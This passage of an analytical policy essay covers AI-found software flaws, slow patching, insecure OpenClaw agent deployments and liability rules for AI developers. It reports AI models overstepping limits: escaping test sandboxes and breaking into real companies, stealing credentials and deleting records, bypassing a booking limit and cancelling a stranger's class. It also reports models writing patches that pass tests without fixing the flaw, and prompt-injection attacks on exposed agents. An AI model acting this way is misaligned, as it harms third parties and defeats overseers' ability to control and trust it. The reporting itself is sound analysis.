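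| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the process. Some confirmed flaws hadn't reached maintainers because nobody had time to report them.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a lower number of fixes. Its researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models found another 11,813 possible flaws between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

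That comparison is too harsh. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German AI news site, notes that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes fixes the ledger doesn't yet mark as such. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries had also been added within the previous two months, so maintainers had had little time to respond.

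Older reports nonetheless show a real backlog. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a copy of its figures in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Even if all 629 patches released by November had been for those early reports, about 60% would still have been unpatched after more than five months. By comparison, Murphy and Stone cite Google's figure that 96.9% of the flaws its Project Zero team reported to software makers were fixed within the team's deadline, normally 90 days.

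Each month from May to November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws and maintainers patched about 100 of those reported so far. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is smaller because some reports are duplicates or false alarms, but someone has to check each report to identify those.

The quality of the reports varies widely. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 of them. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, Poireault reports. But the programmer known as pancake writes in *Myths in R2Land* (2026) that he found no false positives in a batch of 372. He maintains radare2, a tool for analysing programs, mostly alone and as a hobby. The project's policy is to fix any known flaw within 24 hours, which would leave him less than four minutes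 for each one. More than 100 developers took about two months to fix 271 flaws that Mythos had found in Mozilla's Firefox browser.

Anthropic responded to the bottleneck in October by offering to send unreviewed reports to any eligible project that asks for them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't validate findings as quickly as its models produce them. The service gets reports to maintainers sooner, but they have to check the findings themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up.

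Verifying findings before reporting them makes maintainers more likely to fix them, but limits how many are reported. KIberblick verifies every finding from its own small scanning project. Maintainers have fixed 80% of these findings, but there were only 120.

So far, attackers have made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. That low count is less reassuring about flaws that remain secret and unpatched, because attackers could find them independently. Anthropic marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates, and Garrity argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to discover the same flaw.

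### Security teams with more fixes than time

Microsoft's fixes don't protect a bank until the bank installs them. As Krebs on Security explains, security teams often have to test individual updates first, in case they cause problems for other software. A team used to 100 Microsoft fixes a month now gets more than 1,000.

Most of these flaws will never be used in an attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. By mid-October 2026, it had added 26 Microsoft flaws that year, while Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra recommends patching those 26 first. That is sensible, but a flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has exploited it, so the first victims get no warning from it.

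Agents could help a security team sort and test updates, but the team may not use them for this, or may limit what they can do. A team might try an agent on a test network, ask it which fixes are urgent, or let it install them unsupervised. In the Darktrace survey described earlier, most security professionals said AI could act only with human approval. Their answers don't show how many teams run agents every day. The few who said AI could take some remedial actions by itself might have meant quarantining an email rather than restarting a hospital's records server.

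Chainguard, which sells software components that it keeps patched, surveyed 1,300 security leaders. Only 22% rated their AI defence tools as very effective, even though 93% worried that their organisations couldn't fix flaws fast enough to stop AI-driven attacks, according to The IT Nerd's *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (2026). The question wasn't limited to autonomous agents, but a team that doubts its tools has good reason to supervise them, whether or not the law requires it.

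An experiment supports this caution. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to patch six serious, complicated flaws. They varied the instructions and sometimes let the models check their work and try again. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved.

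Few patches met that standard. The models often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Sometimes they fixed the flaw but subtly changed what the program did. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to solve them.

That conclusion may be too broad for routine work, because the flaws were deliberately chosen to be difficult and newer models have come out since. But patches that pass the tests and still leave attackers a way in are particularly dangerous for defenders, because the security team would believe the problem was solved, much like the operators in the repair experiment whose agents declared a system fixed too early.

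Finding more flaws doesn't help a team that can't check them. Zorz (2026) reports in *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* that, in a survey of 214 experts, nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings they hadn't verified. If such a company adds an agent that finds flaws faster, it may just shelve more of them.

### Organisations that patch late

The organisations that Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge" often have few security staff and increase their spending only after an attack. They struggle with much more basic tasks than supervising agents. In the UK survey cited earlier, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

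Late patching has already made some famous attacks possible. In 2017 the self-spreading program WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw in Windows and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released a fix two months before, and the infected computers that could have received it were vulnerable only because nobody had installed it.

The breach at the credit agency Equifax in the same year is more revealing, because Equifax was large and knew about the danger. On 6 March, the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US government warned Equifax, which spread the warning internally and patched most of its systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax didn't shut it down until 30 July. The attackers took the records of about 148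 million Americans.

An internal audit had identified eight weaknesses in Equifax's patching years earlier. It recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax didn't finish the work in time. Responsibility was split between two executives whose departments communicated badly. Equifax had the staff and information it needed, so poor management was largely to blame.

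Some organisations can't install a fix because their suppliers haven't provided one. After researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, the makers of the affected encryption software had a simple fix, but owners of industrial control systems that contained the software had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. This took weeks, and owners whose manufacturer had gone out of business never received a fixed version.

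### Days to attack and months to patch

Recent figures suggest that attackers are much faster than defenders, but the size of the gap depends on which flaws are counted. Rapid7, a security company, studied 43 serious flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026, and attacks began three days after disclosure on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue and got a very different result.

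| What was measured | Time | Flaws included |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to exploitation (Rapid7) | 3 days on average | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in July to September 2026 |
| Publication to confirmed exploitation (Heaton) | 272 days (median) | 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue |
| Disclosure to patching (Moody's) | 87 days (median) | Flaws known to be exploited |
| Disclosure to patching (Moody's) | 107 days (median) | Flaws with no known exploitation |

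Heaton's figure probably exaggerates how slow attackers are. It uses the date when CISA confirmed an attack, which can be long after the first one. CISA also started the catalogue only in 2021 and added many flaws that attackers had been using for years. Even so, Heaton found that CISA had confirmed attacks on 23% of the flaws no later than a week after publication. Attackers use some flaws almost immediately and keep using old ones for years because so many systems remain unpatched.

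The patching figures come from data that the security-ratings company Bitsight collected up to February 2026, before the surge in Microsoft fixes. If organisations patched at a steady rate with a median of 87 days, about 98% of vulnerable systems would still be exposed after three days and 95% after a week. To patch half of them within three days, defenders would need to work 29 times faster. An agent that saved a few days of testing would make little difference to organisations this slow.

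The backlog looks even worse in data from the security company Detectify. Between 86% and 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old, according to *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026). This doesn't mean that firms take over 90 days to fix most flaws, because the flaws they never fix pile up. If a firm fixed 90% of new flaws within a week and never fixed the rest, about 92% of its open flaws would be more than 90 days old after five years.

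Exploitation has increased during 2026, but less than discovery. Selden (2026), in *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem*, cites Google's count that monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. The number of flaws that attackers exploited rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. In Rapid7's data, AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports. A Rapid7 vice-president warned that attacks had not exploded the way discovery had.

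### Why patching takes so long

Equifax and many of WannaCry's victims were late to patch in 2017, before companies had agents to worry about. This suggests that fear of liability or a damaged reputation is not the main cause of slow patching. Slow patching is therefore poor evidence that companies are holding back agents out of caution, though caution about agents may now prolong the delays.

Companies mostly cite downtime, money and testing as reasons for not patching. In the Chainguard survey, larger organisations named operational disruption (48%) and competing revenue priorities (46%) as barriers, while smaller ones cited difficulty testing patches (59%). The IT Nerd also reports that 66% of security leaders at companies with annual revenues above $1 billion admitted that they knowingly left serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies below $250 million.

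The survey's gap could appear even if large and small companies were equally careful with each system, because large companies have more systems and so more chances to leave something unpatched. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a company knowingly leaves a serious flaw on any given system. With 10 systems, it has a 26% chance of doing so on at least one, and with 36 systems, a 67% chance. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the companies with the most to lose are the least careful. Small companies may also have more flaws that they don't know about.

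Concern about disruption is partly concern about reliability, because an agent's mistake can take down a hospital's records server, just as a faulty update can.

Weak liability explains more of the delay than strong liability does, because breached companies seldom pay for the harm to their customers. Murphy and Stone note that Equifax did eventually pay at least $380 million in compensation, and that its chief executive and heads of security and information technology left. But a company that considers such an outcome unlikely has little reason to prepare for it. A company that neglects to install updates is behaving like a careless actor, even though its slowness can look like caution.

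Shortages of staff and equipment also slow defenders down. In the Moody's figures, organisations patched flaws known to be exploited only 20 days sooner than other flaws. If they could patch quickly whenever they chose, the difference would presumably be larger. Murphy and Stone note that many countries have too few security workers, so a company that decides to spend more after an attack may be unable to hire anyone. Updating old systems can take years and may interrupt the business.

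An agent could take over some of this work, such as keeping an inventory of a company's systems, without needing permission to change anything. It might have found the application that Equifax forgot. It also wouldn't have to be as reliable as an agent that installs patches, since a wrong entry in a list rarely shuts anything down. But every company's network is different, so somebody has to adapt the tool and pay to run it continuously. Companies that already neglect updates are among the least likely to do this.

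Faster fixes from software makers can even leave these companies worse off, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Murphy and Stone report that one of them used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from the flaws' public descriptions and the record of code changes. The Russian-speaking hackers mentioned above automated the same approach. When Microsoft releases 1,000 fixes, companies that install them promptly become safer, but attackers can use the fixes as clues for breaking into companies that wait three months. Cloud software largely avoids this problem because the vendor installs the fixes itself, so a small clinic can benefit from its supplier's agents without running any of its own.

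## Careless use without criminal intent

People who give little thought to security can be quick to adopt an agent they find useful, although companies that neglect security are often slow to patch. In early 2026, many people with lawful aims gave an AI agent access to their email, files and accounts, often with little protection.

### The spread of OpenClaw

The agent was OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that it can read email, manage calendars and run commands on the computer. In late January 2026, it gained 80,000 stars within days on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues,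 2026) reports that it had more than 370,000 by August.

A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure interest better than use. Scans of the internet come closer to counting users, though they only find agents that outsiders can reach. The security company Censys had found more than 21,000 reachable agents by 31 January, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March that found about 500,000, of which more than 15,000 had known flaws that would let an attacker run commands on them. OpenClaw's control interface was meant for connections from the user's own machine, but some owners had set it up wrongly and others had opened it to the internet on purpose.

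Users often gave the agent a lot of freedom. Ma and colleagues explain that an agent asked to fix a bug can read the code, edit it, test it and save the changes under the user's name, with few chances for the user to check its work. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) describes a Reddit post about a setup with an exposed control interface, passwords in plain text, too little logging and no sandbox to contain the agent's mistakes. The researchers searched more than 25,000 posts from January to July 2026 and found only 162 that described a concrete security concern. Perhaps few users had problems, or few noticed them.

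Security researchers filed 470 security advisories about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). The software has improved since then. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that an outside audit found 24 flaws, none of them critical, and that the project fixed all those it could act on. But version 2.0, released in August, leaves its new sandbox off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). This version is also easier to install, so it may attract users who know less about security.

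### Users who can't pay and users who misjudge the risk

The theory of judgment-proof injurers explains why people take risks with other people's property, but not why they take risks with their own. Someone with $5,000 in the bank has little to fear from a million-dollar lawsuit because they couldn't pay the damages, but they still lose their email if their agent deletes it.

Many of the documented harms from OpenClaw fell on its own users. The agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Casualty Actuarial Society also reports that criminals had published 341 malicious add-ons by February, which compromised more than 9,000 installations. Owners who took no precautions had probably either misjudged the risk or decided that the agent was worth it.

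Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* asserts that many users neither consider nor fully understand the risks, though Bitsight is a security company and has an interest in saying so. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) found similar evidence in a small experiment, in which ten people used a tool that finds and fixes security problems. Their average rating of their own risk awareness fell from 3.8 to 3.6, and participants said they had previously thought they understood the risks fairly well. With only ten people, though, two lowering their score by one point could account for the fall.

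Users did care about some limits. Ma and colleagues analysed 73,093 posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw, and sorted them by whether the agent had met the user's needs. Concerns such as control and affordability came up disproportionately often when users discussed what the agent cost, what it could access and when it had to ask permission. The agent met the user's needs in 68% of posts about how well it did its job, but in only 11% of posts about exposure to risk. The second figure suggests that many users discovered the risks after they had started using the agent. It doesn't show how often agents cause trouble, because people usually write about risk when something worries them.

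Some of the harm falls on people other than the user. In the Australian case described earlier, an agent allegedly removed a stranger from an exercise class to make room for its user. The security company Aikido tested OpenClaw, running Claude Opus 4.6, on a similar task. The agent bypassed a seven-day booking limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's booking in two, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026).

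Nobody will sue over a missed exercise class, because a lawsuit would cost far more than the class. Small harms like this escape liability even when the user responsible is easy to find and can afford to pay, as almost anyone could for a class. If 100,000 agents each did $50 of damage to a stranger, the total would be $5 million, and there might be no lawsuits.

Most individuals could not pay for $1,000,000 of harm done by their agent, but nobody seems to have tested whether this makes them careless by comparing how rich and poor users set up their agents. When users keep their own passwords in plain text on a computer that strangers can reach, it looks more like misjudgment, because even a user who cared only about what a court could take would guard those passwords.

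### Employees who don't ask permission

An established firm may spend months reviewing an agent, while an employee can install one without telling anybody. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports a survey in which half of workers used unapproved AI tools every month. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes another in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. Both surveys asked about AI tools in general, and many respondents probably only used a chatbot, so the results show that employees will ignore the rules but not how many of them run agents.

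An unapproved agent is more dangerous than an unapproved chatbot because it can act with the employee's own access. *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) treats this as a new problem for companies.

Employees have weaker reasons to be careful than their employers do. Suppose an agent saves an employee effort worth $5,000 a year and has a 1% chance of doing $1,000,000 of harm to customers. The employer would have to pay for that harm, so its expected cost is $10,000 and it would reject the agent. The employee risks only a job. If losing it would be as bad as losing $100,000, the employee's expected cost is $1,000, and installing the agent is worthwhile. Employees of a wealthy company can therefore decide almost as a judgment-proof firm would. The company's insurer might not pay for the harm if the policy has one of the broader AI exclusions.

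The longer a firm takes to review an agent, the more an employee gains by skipping the review, so a firm with very strict procedures could end up with agents that nobody is supervising.

Meta was among the companies that banned OpenClaw, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Month From Hell* (2026). But Meta also had trouble with an approved agent. Bonifield, a reporter for The Verge, describes how an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question from a company forum. The agent also posted a reply by itself, and its advice was wrong. As a result, employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

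Professionals don't always check approved agents closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, 13 of them at large companies, and surveyed another 115. Participants were wary of letting agents delete things or use sensitive data, but how closely they checked also depended on trust and time pressure. The paper cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent overstepped its task, a person had usually approved the action. Requiring approval therefore doesn't guarantee care, even in a firm with a lot to lose.

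### Large firms adopted AI first

Larger American firms use AI more than the smallest ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers a nationally representative survey from December 2025 to May 2026. If having little to lose were the main reason for adopting AI early, the smallest firms should be ahead, because they are the least able to pay for an accident.

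| Number of employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Under 20% |
| 100 to 249 | 32% |
| 250 or more | 37% |

Use barely changed during those months among firms with fewer than 20 employees, and Poleg reports in *AI adoption by firm size* that the pattern lasted into August. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a supplement to the same survey, found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. Banks and law firms have reputations to protect and enough money to be worth suing, so this finding is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim that careless actors deploy faster.

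The official figures are also much lower than some commercial ones. The Casualty Actuarial Society cites a spring 2025 PwC survey of 308 senior executives, in which 79% of companies were already adopting AI agents. Months later, official figures showed that under a fifth of American firms used AI of any kind.

But the Census survey asks whether a firm uses AI in any business function, not how much freedom it gives its agents. A bank therefore counts as a user if its marketing department writes advertisements with a chatbot. A bank also has many more departments than a café, and AI use in any one of them is enough for a "yes". More than half of the firms that used AI used it in three functions or fewer. The Federal Reserve (2026) adds that the survey asked a narrower question until November 2025, which makes growth over a longer period harder to compare.

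Large firms may gain more from AI. In the timing example, the solvent firm waited 15.5 months because each job earned only $40,000. If each job earned $200,000, it would start after 1.6 months, as early as the firm with $200,000 in assets. Starting then wouldn't be careless, because each job would earn enough to cover the expected harm. The survey is good evidence that limited assets don't determine who starts using AI first, but it doesn't rule out that small firms supervise AI less once they have it.

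### Four AI companies whose models broke into real systems

The AI companies' own tests are a more serious counterexample, because few firms have more to lose or know more about the risks. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the models had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

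The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that it had missed in its first search.

All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, Claude was told to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

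| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used stolen credentials to get into a security company |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that it was real |
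| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, about as long as some of the criminals described earlier left their agents unattended. Anthropic had no monitor that could intervene in real time.

Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a test in May in which Google's model guessed passwords and used credentials it had found online. Google said the model stopped in each case once it recognised that the company was real. Irregular had run this test too, and said the cause was the same.

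These were tests rather than products, and companies run them partly to make their models safer. Serious failures were also rare among Anthropic's many runs. But the agents acted on other people's computers without anyone approving each step. The companies that ran them could be found and sued, yet they still didn't check that the tests were sealed off.

### Why having a lot to lose wasn't enough

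Liability can influence a decision only if somebody knows there is a decision to make. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the test machines had internet access, so nobody weighed the possible harm against the cost of preventing it. A firm that expects to pay for accidents should spend more on looking for hidden risks, but it may still search in the wrong areas. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had strengthened its internal security during the spring but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. For these, it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

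The missing precautions weren't expensive compared with the company's resources. Anthropic now wants its partners to check before every test that the environment is sealed, and to tell the model which systems it may attack. The mistake was probably assuming that a test was harmless because everything in it was supposed to be fictional.

Liability was also weaker because the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, so they would not have known to sue. Even a rich and famous company can thus avoid being sued until it chooses to disclose what happened. Anthropic did disclose the break-ins, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Concern for its reputation may have encouraged it to be open, but only after the harm was done.

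Competition can make a firm take risks even when it knows about them. The following table shows the effect on the solvent firm in the timing example, where the chance of harm halves every six months.

| Situation of the solvent firm | Starts after | Chance of harm per job at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the risk correctly and has no rivals | 15.5 months | 4% |
| Thinks the risk is half as large as it is | 9.5 months | 8% |
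| Loses another $40,000 to rivals for every job it skips | 9.5 months | 8% |
| Both | 3.5 months | 16% |

A modest error and moderate competition together lead the firm to start a year earlier, less than two months after the one with only $200,000 to lose. Society gains nothing from the extra haste, because the $40,000 of business that the firm keeps would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

Some evidence suggests that speed mattered at Anthropic. The company says that by spring 2026 it was building training environments (the simulated tasks its models learn from) faster than it could check them. Human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from the automated checks. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It suspects the remaining flaws contributed to the models' behaviour in the incidents. A source told CNN (2026) that more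 capable models need more complex tests, which leaves more room for mistakes.

None of this proves that competition caused the break-ins. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular for the internet access, and such a mistake could happen at a company with no rivals. The freeze also shows that a company can slow down under competitive pressure. Still, Anthropic calls for industry-wide rules to prevent "race-to-the-bottom dynamics", which suggests it doesn't expect each company's caution to be enough.

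Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) later published a letter to Meta calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". More than a dozen state attorneys general also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios.

### Badly secured agents as a gift to criminals

Criminals can benefit from autonomous agents that other people deploy. Ben Collier, a co-author of the study that found little use of agents on criminal forums, tells companies not to panic yet about criminals' own AI. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, he says the "immediate danger" is that companies and members of the public are adopting poorly secured AI systems, which unskilled criminals could exploit.

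An exposed OpenClaw agent is an attractive target because it already has its owner's logins and permission to use them. An intruder who takes it over doesn't have to find the passwords, get past a model's safeguards or pay for the computing. Bitsight set up a decoy that looked like an OpenClaw agent, and the first probes arrived within minutes, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Some attackers tried to trick the AI with hidden instructions. More sophisticated attackers connected directly to the software that controls the AI. They also tried to make that software fall back to older versions of its connection protocol, which lacked fixes for known flaws.

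Other criminals get users to install the malware themselves. By February, 341 malicious add-ons had been found. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that the count had passed 575. This method requires little new skill, since criminals have long disguised malware as useful software.

A single careless service can also expose many agents at once. Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, launched in January 2026, and its founder said he hadn't written any of its code himself. Within days, researchers found a database key in the site's public code. The key gave access to 1.5 million login tokens and 35,000 email addresses, and let anyone rewrite the posts that agents were reading. The Casualty Actuarial Society points out that an attacker could have used this to change the instructions reaching thousands of agents. The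 site went offline briefly for a fix.

Reckless users can help criminals move faster. The thieves and activists in Anthropic's cases ran agents on stolen access keys, and badly secured agents are one source of such keys. The scans don't show how many of the exposed agents criminals have taken over, and someone whose agent keeps working normally may never learn that it was taken over.

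## Measures that could narrow the gap

Governments and AI companies could narrow the gap by slowing careless actors down or by helping responsible ones deploy agents sooner. Compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements would slow some reckless small firms, but they wouldn't affect anyone the government can't identify. Many other proposals place the responsibility on AI developers, because a hospital, a start-up and a thief may all use the same company's model.

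### Making developers pay for harm their users do

If a user can't pay for all the harm an agent does, the law could make the developer pay the rest. In the worked example, a job earns $40,000, and $20,000 of care cuts the chance of $1,000,000 of harm from 6% to 1%. If the developer owes the $800,000 that the firm with $200,000 can't pay, a careless customer costs the developer $48,000 on average and a careful one $8,000. A developer that can tell them apart will charge the careless one more.

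| The firm's choice | Cost of care and its own liability | Extra charge from the developer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without care | $12,000 | $48,000 | −$20,000 |
| Deploy with care | $22,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |

The firm now takes care and makes $10,000, as the solvent firm does. This works like insurance that the customer can't refuse. It would also give developers a strong reason to keep criminals out, because a careless deployment by the criminal who pays in one case out of 100 would cost a liable developer an average of $59,400.

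Unlike an insurer, a developer can change the agent. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) argues that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than users, who lack the expertise and don't control the design. Haykel suggests that courts could presume a developer liable if its agent departed from industry best practice, unless the developer showed that it had taken reasonable precautions.

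In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil proposes making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, as American law already does for people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite. Under negligence law, a developer that takes the standard precautions will probably owe nothing, even if it knows those precautions may not be enough.

The largest accidents could bankrupt developers too. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The more profitable way has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and the other has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might protect it from liability. Ramakrishnan therefore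 prefers negligence, but would let juries infer carelessness when a model behaves in an obviously unacceptable way.

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If 1,000 near misses happened for every $1 trillion catastrophe, a court could charge the developer an extra $1 billion for each near miss. If only 10 happened, the charge would have to be $100 billion each, which few developers could pay. Weil accepts that the approach fails if near misses are too rare.

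### Objections to developer liability

Developer liability can make users less careful if it replaces their own. A solvent firm that owed nothing for its agent's accidents would have no reason to spend $20,000 on care, unless its contract made it repay the developer. Adding the developer's liability to the user's is safer. Even then, the developer may be unable to tell which customers are careful. If so, it would have to charge the full $48,000 to the firm with $200,000, and the job would no longer be worth doing. This would stop a careless deployment, but also a worthwhile careful one.

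Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage useful work. For example, a model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it might train the model to teach less. Defenders could suffer too, since AI models already refuse many of their legitimate requests, and liability would give developers more reason to train models to refuse.

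Liability would put particular pressure on developers of open-weight models. After publishing a model, a developer can't monitor its users, charge risky ones more or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer facing large claims might stop publishing its strongest models. This would deprive some criminals of a tool they can run privately, but it would also hurt independent safety researchers and small defenders. Ramakrishnan argues that once many models have strong hacking abilities, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers.

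Criminals could also use foreign models. Weil points out that courts may struggle to collect from a developer with few assets in the victim's country. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, includes a section on registering foreign AI providers, according to the section titles on congress.wiki. Registration could give victims somebody to sue, but they might still be unable to collect any money.

A government could instead hold the host liable, meaning the cloud company that rents out the computers on which a model runs. The host may be in the country and able to pay damages even if the developer is not. But the host often can't see what an agent is doing, and a criminal who owns a powerful enough computer doesn't need a host. Stolen access keys also hide who is using a model.

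Developer liability is most effective at restraining reckless users who buy access from a company that courts can hold liable. It affects criminals mainly by making such companies more selective about their customers.

### Protecting firms that meet a standard

A safe harbour protects a firm from some lawsuits if it meets a set standard. This could help firms that are waiting for the law to settle. The bank in the earlier example would make $30,000 on average by installing an agent now, or $40,000 by waiting a year for a court ruling. If it could buy a certificate for $20,000 a year that protected it from liability, it could start now, then drop the certificate if the court ruled in its favour and keep it otherwise. Its average profit from starting now would rise to $70,000, so it would have no reason to wait.

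A firm may stop worrying about accidents once it has the certificate. The next table shows how the solvent firm in the worked example would respond to a demanding standard and a lenient one. The lenient standard requires only a $2,000 audit, which cuts the chance of harm from 6% to 5%.

| Rule | Spending on care | Firm's total average cost | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
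| Safe harbour with a demanding standard | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Safe harbour with a lenient standard | $2,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 |

The lenient safe harbour makes a careful firm careless. Even under the demanding one, the firm gains nothing from precautions beyond the standard, and it would deploy an agent for any job worth more than $20,000, although the care and the remaining harm together cost $30,000.

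Haykel describes two American bills from 2025 that would create safe harbours for developers. Under one of them, California's SB 813, the attorney general would license private organisations to audit and certify developers, who could use the certificates as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Haykel warns that these organisations would need paying clients and might compete by being lenient. Even a rigorous audit could become obsolete within weeks or months, and the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice.

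The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their products. In return, developers would have to publish the products' limits and known failures. The professionals would remain fully responsible for their decisions, so the bill might encourage a developer to sell a medical agent while making doctors more hesitant to use it. A safe harbour meant to encourage hospitals to deploy agents would have to protect the hospitals themselves.

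Haykel also considers weaker forms of protection. One is a cap on damages, which would have to be high enough that the solvent firm still takes care. In the worked example, that means at least $400,000. A cap of $200,000 would give that firm the same incentives as the firm that owns only $200,000, so it would stop taking care. Another option is to block claims only from customers who chose to use the agent. Strangers could still sue, so the developer would still have a reason to protect them.

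Safe harbours help responsible firms move sooner but do little to slow careless ones. The firm with $200,000 would ignore a $20,000 certificate because a careless deployment costs it only $12,000 on average. Haykel likewise expects bad actors and cash-strapped developers to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

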